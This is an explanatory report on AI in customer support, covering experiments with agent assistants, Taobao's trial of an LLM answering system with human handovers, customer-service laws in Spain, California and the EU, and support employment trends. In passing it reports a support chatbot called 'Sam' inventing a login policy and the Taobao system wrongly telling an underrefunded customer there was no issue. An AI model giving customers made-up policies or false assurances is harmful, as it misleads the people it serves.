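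All three assistants are old by the standards of late 2026. A current model might help experienced workers too, since it can both reason about a fault and recall how others fixed it. The same improvement also makes it easier for a firm to let software answer the customer directly, without a support worker.

### What workers themselves report

In the meal-delivery experiment, support workers also rated their mood at the end of each day, from "very unhappy" to "very happy". Zhang and Narayandas report in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that those who worked only on chats were happier once they had the assistant, especially if they were new. Without it, the average worker needed more than a year in the job to feel as happy as a beginner who had it.

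The assistant worked only in chats, and workers who also answered phone calls and emails felt worse than before on days when they did other work. Zhang and Narayandas think the assistant had raised these workers' expectations. Ignoring this could hurt a firm, because companies often try new tools in one channel first.

The assistant made workers less likely to report feeling unhappy, but also less likely to report feeling very happy. In interviews, workers described solving a customer's problem as one of the rewards of the job. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that workers get less of that reward when they mostly click on the assistant's suggestions, but did not test this directly.

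Alibaba ran an anonymous survey five months after its experiment and got 834 valid responses. About two-thirds of respondents said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy, about half when a case was complex, and only 28% when it was simple. Among workers with low performance ranks, 71% agreed the suggestions helped their work, compared with 62% of those with the highest rank. Of the 35 highest-ranked workers who wrote comments, about half were worried about accuracy.

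This survey is weaker evidence than the experiment. The employer ran it, and people who disliked the tool may have had less reason to reply. A fifth of respondents said they had been in the job for more than two years, so the respondents can't all have taken part in the experiment, which was limited to newer workers. The mood ratings at the meal-delivery company are more independent, because Zhang and Narayandas collected them themselves. Neither the survey responses nor the mood ratings come from a union's survey.

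People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* cites a study of software developers who believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The experiments are therefore better evidence about speed than workers' own reports, which are more useful for learning how the job feels.

### Pace, targets and monitoring

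Workers at the software company typically earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. They thought the assistant may have raised some workers' bonuses, but told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that companies commonly raise a target when too many people meet it.

Suppose a worker solves 2.0 problems per hour and would get a bonus at 2.2. The assistant raises her rate to 2.3, so she earns the bonus. If the company then raises the target to 2.5, she loses the bonus even though she still solves 15% more problems than she did without the assistant. She now has to work harder to earn what she earned in her first months with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so their study couldn't show how often this happened.

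Faster work can also mean fewer breaks. A worker who finishes a chat four minutes early may get a short rest or the next customer immediately, depending on how the company assigns chats. At the software company, workers handled more chats per hour, so at least part of the saved time went into more work.

Assistants also make close monitoring easier. To suggest a reply, the software has to read the whole conversation as it happens, and it can record whether the worker followed the suggestion. Taobao's data include how long each worker's cursor was active in the message box, how many seconds the worker took to decide on a suggestion, and when the worker switched to another chat. Researchers need such data to find out why quality fell, but a manager could also use it to question a worker about every pause.

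Recording whether workers follow suggestions is especially risky if following them becomes a target. Workers at the software company ignored most suggestions, some of which were probably wrong. If their pay depended on following suggestions, they would have a reason to send a customer a fix they knew would not work. None of the three experiments measured how monitoring affects stress or quality.

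### Harder cases and fewer easy ones to learn on

Many firms use an assistant alongside an answering system, which handles the easy requests first and leaves workers with harder ones. An assistant alone does not have this effect. In T-Tech's experiment, described earlier, each conversation that still needed a person took roughly a third more of a worker's time.

When an answering system handles many of the easy requests, time targets set before it was introduced can make good workers look slow. Suppose 60 of every 100 requests are easy and take 5 minutes each, and the other 40 take 20 minutes each. The average is 11 minutes. If the system closes 50 of the easy ones, the average for the rest rises to 17 minutes, although nobody is working any slower. The day may also be more tiring, because workers get fewer easy tasks, such as password resets, between difficult customers.

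Easy requests give new workers a rest and let them learn the product, the ticketing system and how to talk to customers, with little risk if they make a mistake. In this example, easy requests fall from 60% of the queue to 20%, so a beginner gets difficult cases almost from the first day.

It is still unclear whether an assistant can make up for this. An assistant helped beginners learn faster at the software company, but half of the chats there were about the two most common subjects. At Taobao, customers had to try a chatbot before reaching a person, and the weakest workers still gained the most from the assistant. That is mildly reassuring, although the chatbot could offer only a fixed set of solutions and probably left many easy requests for people. No experiment has yet followed beginners who have an assistant while a modern answering system takes most of the easy requests.

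A firm can also send beginners some requests that the answering system could have closed. In the worked example from the previous section, a request costs $12 when a person handles it and about $4.80 when the system closes it. Giving a new worker 200 such requests would therefore cost about an extra $1,440, far less than the $10,000 to $20,000 that firms lose when a support worker leaves.

Some of the remaining work is new. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones. Tasks like this, including editing knowledge base articles and checking samples of answers, may give experienced workers a break from the queue and a way to use what they know. But working with these systems is not always a promotion. According to Wang and colleagues, the people in Taobao's experiment with an answering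 system were remote gig workers paid by the piece, including those who supervised it.

### Should top performers be paid for training the assistant?

The software company's best workers supplied many of the examples the assistant learned from. Their colleagues then became much faster, but the best workers gained almost nothing, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Bonuses depended partly on speed and on solving problems, so the best workers may have earned the least from the assistant despite contributing the most to it.

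A worker who coaches a colleague helps one person at a time and usually knows about it. An assistant can spread her methods to thousands of people and keep using them after she has left, and it may also help the company replace her. These differences weaken the usual argument against extra pay, which is that the company already pays for these conversations, since workers write them during working hours, and that companies have always used good employees' methods to train new ones.

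Top workers at the software company increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions instead of writing their own replies. If this continues, later versions of the model will learn partly from earlier versions' suggestions, and fewer new solutions will enter the training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this during the study, since workers who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier. But they suggest that companies may need to reward workers for contributing good examples.

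It is hard to decide how much each person should get. Let *V(S)* be the assistant's value when the company trains it on the conversations of a group of workers *S*. One way to measure worker *i*'s contribution is to ask how much value the company would lose without her conversations:

$$c_i=V(S)-V(S\setminus\{i\})$$

With hundreds of good workers, removing any one worker's conversations would barely reduce the assistant's value, because others have solved the same problems in similar ways. If the company removed all their conversations, though, the assistant might lose most of its value. Paying each worker only for the value lost without their own conversations, *cᵢ*, would therefore pay the group far less than it contributed. A shared bonus for everyone whose conversations the company uses avoids this problem but gives each person little reason to write an especially good reply.

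Retrieval makes it easier to reward individual contributions. When a worker writes a new article and the assistant links to it, the company can track how often colleagues use it and whether customers come back afterwards. A bonus based only on use would favour articles about common problems, although a fix for a rare fault may save more time per use. It would also tempt workers to write near-copies of popular articles. Paying skilled workers for the hours they spend writing and reviewing is simpler, because the company doesn't have to put a price on every conversation.

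## How do customers fare when a machine answers first?

At firms with an answering system, many customers must go through software before they can reach a person. The best evidence of the effect on them is a randomised experiment that the shopping site Taobao ran in August 2024. On the requests the system could take, chats were shorter than when people answered, and customers came back about as often but gave clearly lower ratings.

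### The experiment at Taobao

In 2024, Taobao's roughly 38,000 support workers answered up to a million chats a day during big sales. Before the experiment, a rule-based chatbot sorted the requests and workers handled the ones it could not solve. Alibaba then built a system based on a language model to handle the most standard of these requests instead of the workers.

The system inferred the customer's issue from the order and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and carried out the fix in the company's written procedure. Each chat had a support worker who could watch and take over at any time. Two programs also monitored the chat, one for signs that the customer was getting frustrated and one for requests beyond what the system could do. Either could trigger a handover to the worker.

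Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Alibaba, studied 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, the workers answered every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the system while answering their other chats themselves, and the other 345 worked as before. The system could handle only standard requests, which made up 39,432 chats (5.8%). Alibaba labelled these chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of request with and without the system.

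| Chats | Length | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the system (5.8%) | −16.8% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| Not suitable (94.2%) | −1.8% | No change | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3.2% | No change | No clear change |

A fall of 0.41 points is roughly equivalent to one in ten of the customers who left a rating giving one star instead of five.

The effect on repeat contacts is uncertain. Among the suitable chats, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and unlikely to be due to chance. The system may have left slightly more problems unsolved, though the rise is small compared with the 43% of all Taobao chats that led to another contact.

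### Four kinds of chat

To find out where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues divided the chats the system handled into four groups. They matched each chat with one that a worker in the other half of the experiment had answered from the start. The matched chats had similar issues, customers, workers and opening messages. Wang and colleagues found good matches for 11,069 of the system's chats.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length as published | Length as an ordinary percentage | Repeat contacts | Rating |
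|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over because the request was beyond the system | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No change | No change |
| Software handed over because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker decided to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points, may be chance | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No change | −0.86 |

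The table gives length twice because the published percentages are differences in the natural logarithm of the chat's length. A difference of *β* corresponds to an ordinary change of

$$e^{\beta}-1$$

For small changes the two are almost the same, but a difference of −0.646 means that the chats were 48% shorter, not 65%.

Customers transferred to a human agent because the system couldn't handle their request spent about a fifth longer in the chat, but they were no less satisfied and no more likely to contact support again. When the system transferred frustrated customers, chats took 50% longer, more customers contacted support again, and ratings fell by almost a full point.

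Ratings fell almost as far in chats without a handover as in the frustrated group, which is surprising because the system finished these chats in about half the usual time and customers came back no more often. Chats without a handover were also four times as common as those with a frustrated customer. When each group is weighted by its number of chats, those without a handover account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, and those with a frustrated customer for less than a fifth. Better handovers alone would therefore reverse only a small part of the fall.

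The matching is limited to what was known when the chat began. The frustrated group consists of chats that had already gone wrong, and some of those customers would have become angry with a person too, so the system probably did less harm in this group than the table suggests. For chats without a handover, the bias should make the harm look smaller, since neither the software nor the worker saw any reason to step in, and this makes their low ratings more striking.

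### Why late handovers go badly

In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 for an order and got only 598 back. The system checked the refund and replied that it had gone through and there was no issue. The customer asked again, and a worker took over. The worker confirmed the order number, found a service fee that the customer had not included in the refund request, and refunded that too, and the customer thanked the worker twice.

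That handover came after three exchanges. Handovers because of frustration usually came later, when the customer's messages had turned negative. The study's averages imply that frustrated customers went through roughly seven exchanges with the system before a person took over, which is as long as an average chat at Taobao. Customers whose requests were beyond the system went through about three.

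Workers who took over frustrated customers also seem to have tried less hard. Wang and colleagues counted the workers' messages after each handover and had a language model grade them.

| After the handover | Request beyond the system | Frustrated customer | Worker's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Messages the worker sent | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
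| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Effort to find out more (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Quality of the solution (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

The workers stayed just as polite, but they asked fewer questions, explained less and followed up less. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after concluding that effort makes no difference. A worker who inherits an angry customer may decide that the rating will be bad whatever they do.

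Most of these differences are modest, however. The largest is in the worker's share of the exchanges, and it mainly reflects the late handover, since a longer conversation with the system leaves the worker with a smaller share. One fewer message and a slightly vaguer solution probably don't explain a fall of almost a full point. The customer's experience before the worker arrived likely matters more.

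Pay may have made workers less careful with all chats suitable for the system, because their pay for those chats depended only on the number they handled, while their pay for other chats also depended on quality. This can't explain why frustrated customers got less effort than other customers the system had handed over, because the pay was the same for both. But a firm that wants workers to rescue difficult conversations should probably count those conversations toward the quality bonus.

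Nobody randomized the timing of the handovers, so the case for earlier handover rests on comparing different kinds of chat. Workers who stepped in on their own did so early, and their customers came back slightly less often, if anything. But these customers' ratings still fell by half a point, while ratings did not fall after equally early handovers for requests the system could not handle, so timing is only part of the explanation. Workers may have stepped in mainly where they could already see the customer losing patience. A better test would vary when the software alerts the worker.

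### Designing the handover

At Taobao, a worker was already assigned to each customer's chat, so a handover did not put the customer at the back of a queue, and the worker typically replied within about 20 seconds. Elsewhere, the system often hands customers to a general queue, where a frustrated customer may wait ten minutes and then have to explain the problem again. Taobao's results may therefore be close to the best that a firm could expect from a system of that quality.

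Workers who supervised the system full-time might notice trouble sooner. But Wang and colleagues warn that these workers would spend all day with customers whom the software had just failed to help, which could exhaust them, and that they might gradually forget how to handle a request from start to finish. Taobao's workers supervised the system and also handled whole requests themselves, which kept up their skills but meant that they sometimes noticed a struggling customer too late. A more sensitive frustration detector would reduce the need to choose between these arrangements, but it would also transfer more customers who were doing fine. Many of those customers might not mind, given the low ratings in chats without a handover.

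The information passed to the worker also matters. In the refund example, the worker could see the earlier messages and only had to confirm the order number. For the employee with the VPN problem, a good handover would include her exact error message, the steps she had tried and the result of each, so that the worker doesn't ask her to restart the laptop again. It would also include any changes the system had told her to make, in case one had caused a new fault.

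### A small gain for everyone else

When workers supervised the system, their chats with customers whose requests never went to it were also 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. These workers switched to another customer slightly less often and spent six seconds less away from each chat, out of an average of 213 seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system freed some of the workers' attention for the requests that needed it most.

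The size of this gain is a little puzzling. The system finished only about a third of the suitable chats without help, or roughly 2% of all chats, so it can't have freed much of the workers' time. Six seconds is also a small change in a chat of almost eight minutes. The quality bonus may have contributed, because it gave workers a reason to spend any spare attention on these other chats.

If the gain is real, it made up for the loss because it applied to 94% of chats. The average rating across all chats rose by 0.06 points, which may be chance. Service improved for customers with unusual requests and worsened for those with routine ones.

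That balance depends on how many chats the system takes. If both effects stayed the same size per chat, the average rating would start to fall once the system took more than about 18% of chats. Current systems often take far more than that. They also free more of the workers' time, so the gain for other customers could grow too, unless the firm uses the freed time to cut staff.

### Why do ratings fall if the problem gets solved?

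The system and the workers followed the same written procedures, so a customer with a given problem should have got the same refund from either. They therefore plausibly solved about as many problems, and the lower ratings probably reflect how the conversation felt. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings in chats without a handover to the system's style of communication. For example, telling a customer who is 55 short that a refund "has been successfully processed" may be accurate but still annoy them.

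Some customers may also rate any machine lower, whatever it writes. The experiment can't distinguish dislike of the system's manner from dislike of machines in general, because it did not vary what customers believed they were talking to. Some customers clearly wondered who was answering, since expressing that doubt was one of the signs of frustration that triggered a handover.

A less favorable explanation is that the system made more customers give up, which repeat contacts don't measure. That would shorten chats and lower ratings while leaving repeat contacts level, as happened in the chats without a handover. Only a follow-up survey of customers could check this.

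The ratings are also limited because customers rated only 17% of chats. About the same share left a rating with and without the system, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the ratings represent all customers. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 customers are happy and would give five stars, and 400 are unhappy and would give one.

| | Happy customers who rate | Unhappy customers who rate | Share of all customers who rate | Average rating |
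|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answer | 17% of 600 = 102 | 17% of 400 = 68 | 17.0% | 3.4 |
| System answers | 14% of 600 = 84 | 21% of 400 = 84 | 16.8% | 3.0 |

The average falls by 0.4 points, about as much as at Taobao. This happens only because different customers are rating, since no customer has become less happy and the share who rate has hardly changed.

In Taobao's matched comparison for frustrated customers, 23% of chats have a rating, against 15% to 17% in the other three comparisons. Half of the chats in each comparison are ordinary ones that a person answered. If customers rated 17% of those, the usual share, about 30% of the frustrated customers must have left a rating. Angry people seem keener to give their opinion, so the published fall for this group probably overstates the fall among all its customers. The fall for chats without a handover is harder to dismiss, because customers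 in that comparison were no more likely than usual to leave a rating.

### How much carries over to current systems

The Taobao system dates from May 2024 and handed over almost two-thirds of its chats. A current system would probably hand over far fewer, as T-Tech's did. But T-Tech compared its system with an older chatbot, so its experiment can't show whether customers would have preferred a person.

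Better models should reduce failures caused by misunderstanding the request, but they may do less about low ratings in chats that already end without a visible failure. A newer model would fix much of that problem if customers objected to the clumsy wording of 2024, but not if they object to machines or to being stuck with a rule that nobody will bend. Each firm also decides how to design the handover, and a better model doesn't shorten the queue for a person.

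### What customers gain

The main benefit of an answering system is that it is available immediately and at any hour. How much this is worth depends on how long the customer would otherwise have waited. Let *t* be the total time it takes to get the problem fixed by a person, including the queue, *a* the time that an attempt with the system takes, and *r* the chance that the attempt succeeds. A customer who has to try the system first needs on average

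$$a+(1-r)\,t$$

This is less than *t* only if

$$r>\frac{a}{t}$$

Suppose the employee's VPN fails at 11 in the morning. A support worker would answer after two minutes and need ten more to fix the problem, so *t* is 12 minutes. If the system takes five minutes per attempt, sending her to it first saves time on average only if it solves more than 42% of such problems. If the VPN fails at 11 at night and the help desk opens at 8, *t* is more than nine hours, and trying the system first saves time on average even if it solves only 1 problem in 100.

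Customers get most of the benefit and little of the harm when a firm uses an automated system mainly at night and during outages. If the system answers first even when a support worker is free, the firm may be wasting customers' time to save its own.

Customers may also be able to write in their own language instead of waiting for someone who speaks it. Near-perfect scores on the Japanese version of the phone-company test suggest that the best models have very little trouble with major languages. Some people also find it less embarrassing to tell a machine than a colleague that they have forgotten their password again.

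### What customers lose

Customers most often complain about dead ends, where the system offers the same three articles however they reword the question. They also complain about having to repeat everything after a handover and being unable to find a way to reach a person. Samuel Levine, New York City's commissioner for consumer protection, accused companies of having "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

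Human support has many of the same faults. The preamble to Spain's new customer service law, BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), describes complaints from customers who had to call repeatedly and got different, even contradictory, answers from staff who sometimes lacked training. This description covers ordinary call centres as well as machines. To be fair, an answering system should be compared with the support customers would otherwise have received, including time spent in the queue.

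Opinion polls give a more negative picture than the experiments do, but they often measure something else. *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025), an article on the legal news site TCPAWorld, reports a survey by Data for Progress, an American polling group, in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems more frustrating than human support. CBS News cited the same figure when reporting on a Senate bill that would help callers reach a person. Automated phone systems include the old menus that ask callers to press 1 for billing, so the figure reveals little about current language models. A general preference for people also doesn't account for waiting time, and respondents might answer differently if the choice were between a machine now and a person in forty minutes.

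Customers' behavior is more informative. In the Gartner survey described earlier, customers were increasingly taking service problems to outside AI tools, but not to companies' own chatbots. Many customers are evidently willing to ask a machine for help, but prefer one they chose themselves and whose maker has nothing to gain from keeping them away from the company's staff.

### Who gets the worst service

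A machine that works well on average can still work badly for particular groups. The test by Seshadri and colleagues showed gaps by age and dialect. According to the preamble in the BOE, Spanish statistics show that digital skills are lower among older people, people on low incomes and people in smaller towns. These customers are more likely to need a person and less likely to know how to get past the machine to reach one. In technical support, customers whose internet connection is down also can't use a web chat.

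A text-based system is an improvement for some customers. A deaf customer who can't use a phone line may get a full answer in a chat, and a customer who reads slowly can take as long as she likes. Either customer may be worse off if the firm replaces its chat with a voice system. An average rating doesn't show these differences, so a firm would have to compare results by age, language and disability, and by whether customers used the phone or the website.

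### The right to reach a person

Lawmakers have started to guarantee access to a person, though most of these rules are very new or not yet in force.

#### Spain

Spain has one of the most detailed laws on automated customer service. According to the text in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, a firm may not rely only on answering machines or similar tools for customer service. A chatbot or phone system must let the customer ask for a person at any moment, starting from the main menu. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves, and the firm may not cut off a call because the wait is too long.

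The law also requires firms to answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average". A plain 95% rule would require 95 of every 100 customers to get through within three minutes, but with the words "on average", a firm could argue that some of those 95 may wait much longer as long as others get through at once. The English summary by the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) repeats both conditions without resolving the ambiguity.

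A customer unhappy with the support worker can ask for a supervisor. If no supervisor is free within three minutes, the firm may call back later the same working day. Callers who are 65 or older or have a disability get priority, and deaf customers can choose text messages or a video call with a sign-language interpreter. If a customer says they never reached anyone, the firm has to prove that it complied.

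The law covers suppliers of any size that provide basic services such as electricity, transport and telecommunications. It also covers other firms that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in yearly sales or a balance sheet above €43 million. Phone and internet companies follow their own sector's rules first, and this law applies where those rules don't. It doesn't apply when an employee calls her own company's IT help desk, because she is not a consumer.

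The law took effect on 28 December 2025 but gives firms a year to adapt. *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela*, an article from the Spanish legal publisher El Derecho, puts the general deadline at 28 December 2026. Customers therefore can't yet count on the three-minute rule in early December 2026.

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that offer a customer service chatbot to people in California (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). It covers phone and digital channels, including those of companies based outside California.

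When a customer in California asks for a person, the company has to try to connect one within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The callback can come up to one business day later, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which cites the technology site Ars Technica.

This is a much weaker guarantee than Spain's. Fifteen minutes is about twice the length of an average chat at Taobao, and a customer whose internet is down on a Friday evening may wait until Monday for the call. But the revenue threshold covers the large companies that receive most complaints, and customers are better off with a slow route to a person than with no route at all.

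#### Proposals in New York and Washington

A New York City rule, still a proposal as of 20 October 2026, would require companies to offer customers a person instead of the chatbot. It would also require help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and forbid systems from repeatedly sending customers back to menus that don't answer their question. Sundaram reports that the city called the rule the first of its kind in the country, although Newsom had signed California's law three weeks earlier. The ban on repeated menus goes beyond California's main requirement because it covers the quality of the machine's help, not only access to a person.

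A bill in the US Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The requirement would cover calls answered by a foreign call centre or an AI system, according to a summary by Senator Gallego's office. The House version would require the transfer to be immediate, according to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. Companies would also have to certify their compliance every year to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency.

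The bill has not become law. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), the official record of the Senate version, lists no action after its introduction and referral to a committee on 29 July 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in January 2027. The consumer advocate Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, contrasts Congress's inaction with the new state laws.

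### The right to know that it is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people to make sure those people know they are talking to AI, unless this is already obvious. The law firm Sidley lists chatbots and voice assistants among the systems covered. The notice has to be clear and accessible and come no later than the first interaction, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, so a line at the bottom of the terms and conditions would not be enough.

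The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article. The guidelines are not binding, as CMS notes, but the article is. National authorities and the Commission gained on the same date the power to enforce it, according to a Commission press release (2026).

Under this rule, Cursor would now have to tell customers in the EU that "Sam", the system that invented a login policy in 2025, is an AI. That might have led some of them to check the policy before cancelling. But Article 50 gives customers no right to reach a person, so a company can comply just by telling them they are talking to a machine, unless a national law such as Spain's requires more.

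Starting in January 2027, California's law will forbid companies from presenting a chatbot as a human. New York City's proposal and the bill in Congress would both require companies to disclose that they are using an automated or AI system.

| Place | Reaching a person | Knowing that it is a machine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | At any moment, with a three-minute target | EU rule applies | In force, with a general deadline of 28 December 2026 to comply |
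| European Union | No general right in the AI Act | Notice at the first interaction, unless obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California | An attempt within 15 minutes, or a callback within one business day | Chatbot may not pose as a human | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City | Option of a person | Notice required | Proposed |
| US Congress | Transfer to a person in the United States | Notice required | Introduced, not passed |

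The rules on reaching a person may help customers more than the rules on disclosure, because they let the customer decide when the handover happens. At Taobao, either the software or the worker initiated it, and the software often detected frustration too late. A customer who can ask for a person from the first message doesn't have to become angry first. Whether this works will depend on staffing, since customers will still have to wait in a queue if the firm employs too few people.

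## Has automation reduced the number of support jobs?

Automation has probably reduced hiring for support jobs, especially of young people, but it has not yet caused mass layoffs. The two main support occupations in the United States still employed about 3.4 million people in 2025. Customer service employment had fallen sharply since 2022, but technical support employment had not. AI's share of the fall is disputed, because interest rates rose and firms changed their hiring in the same years.

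### Two occupations with different trends

American statistics divide first-line support between two occupations. Customer service representatives answer questions, process orders and handle complaints for every kind of business. Computer user support specialists, also called help-desk technicians, solve technical problems, and many also install equipment and train users. Someone who talks callers through restarting a router could plausibly be counted in either occupation.

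The table gives the latest counts and projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, updated in August 2026.

| | Customer service representatives | Computer user support specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2025 | 2,666,000 | 750,600 |
| Projected jobs in 2035 | 2,524,100 | 724,400 |
| Projected change | −141,800 (−5.3%) | −26,200 (−3.5%) |
| Median yearly wage in 2025 | $44,770 | $61,860 |

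The agency expects both occupations to shrink while total US employment grows by 3.5% over the same decade. Even so, a fall of 5.3% over ten years is only about half a percent a year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives automation as the main reason in both cases. For technical support, it wrote in its previous edition that organisations would keep introducing chatbots for troubleshooting, which might free some specialists for more complex cases but would reduce the number needed overall. For customer service, it expects AI to make office workers more efficient and so limit demand for them (*Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, 2026).

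The projection for customer service may underestimate job losses. An earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* counted 2,982,900 jobs in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700 by 2032. By 2025 the count was 316,900 lower, almost twice the loss projected for the whole decade. Changes in how the agency compiles its figures may explain part of the difference. But its separate survey of employers also showed a fall of 130,180 jobs (4.8%) in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. That survey pools three years of responses, so its year-to-year changes are rough too.

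The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in *Employment Projections* (2026) that it generally adjusts its projections for new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. It advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the projected changes rather than the exact numbers.

In technical support, by contrast, the agency's count is about 21,000 higher for 2025 than for 2024. A rise between two editions is weak evidence of growth, but it gives no sign that the projected decline has begun. One possible reason is that some of the work is physical, such as replacing a broken laptop, which a chatbot can't do. Another is that employees' IT problems often need account changes, which many firms have been slower to hand over to software than questions about orders and bills.

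A fall in customer service jobs doesn't show that AI caused it, because firms also moved work abroad and improved their websites, and some had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing occupations helps a little. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations considered exposed to AI lost 0.2% of their jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The gap is small, but customer service was among the occupations with the largest losses.

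### What payroll records show

Payroll records give more detail than these yearly totals, including each worker's age and employer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The study covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of the software company's assistant described earlier.

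They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could affect each job's tasks. Customer service representatives and computer user support specialists are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and software developers.

There was no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

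Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had grown as fast as the rest, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall is therefore

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept growing since. Older workers show no comparable gap. By June 2026, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths had risen by about 10%.

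Most of the 19% gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, so it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations.

Base pay changed little. So far, firms seem to have responded to falling demand for young support workers by hiring fewer of them rather than by lowering starting wages. The records leave out bonuses, which can be a large part of support workers' pay, so their total pay may have changed without showing up in this study.

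### What they show about support

The 19% gap covers hundreds of occupations, so it does not measure the loss of support jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list customer support among the occupations where employment of young workers has declined substantially, but they show this in a chart without stating a figure. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported a 20% fall in employment of young software developers since late 2022 and noted "similar findings for customer service". There is less evidence on technical support, because their chart of computer occupations combines help-desk technicians with programmers and network administrators.

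The researchers also compared occupations by how people use AI in them. They used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly worked with the model. In Anthropic's later data, customer service is among the occupations where people hand over tasks the most.

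This decline fits the difference between answering systems and assistants. Assistants help beginners most, which should make beginners more attractive to hire, while answering systems take the easy requests that beginners would have handled. If assistants had the larger effect on hiring, support would probably employ more young people, so the decline suggests that answering systems had the larger effect. The data can't confirm this because they don't show which software each firm uses.

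In occupations where few workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. Customer service representatives typically need only a high school diploma, so a few years in the job may not protect them much.

More recent data show the same broad pattern. Employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% in the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP's research group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* contrasts customer service representatives with home health aides, whose work is physical and personal. Among the aides, the youngest workers have made the largest gains.

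### How reliable is the 19%?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. To test several other explanations, they compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, at firms with records since 2018.

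| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, may be chance |

Adjusting for education makes by far the largest difference, cutting the gap in half. Graduates who were at school or university during the pandemic may have learned less, in which case the gap is partly unrelated to AI. But AI may also do best at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The pandemic explanation matters less for customer service, where most jobs don't need a degree. Occupations with few graduates also show a clear gap on their own, which worse university education can't explain.

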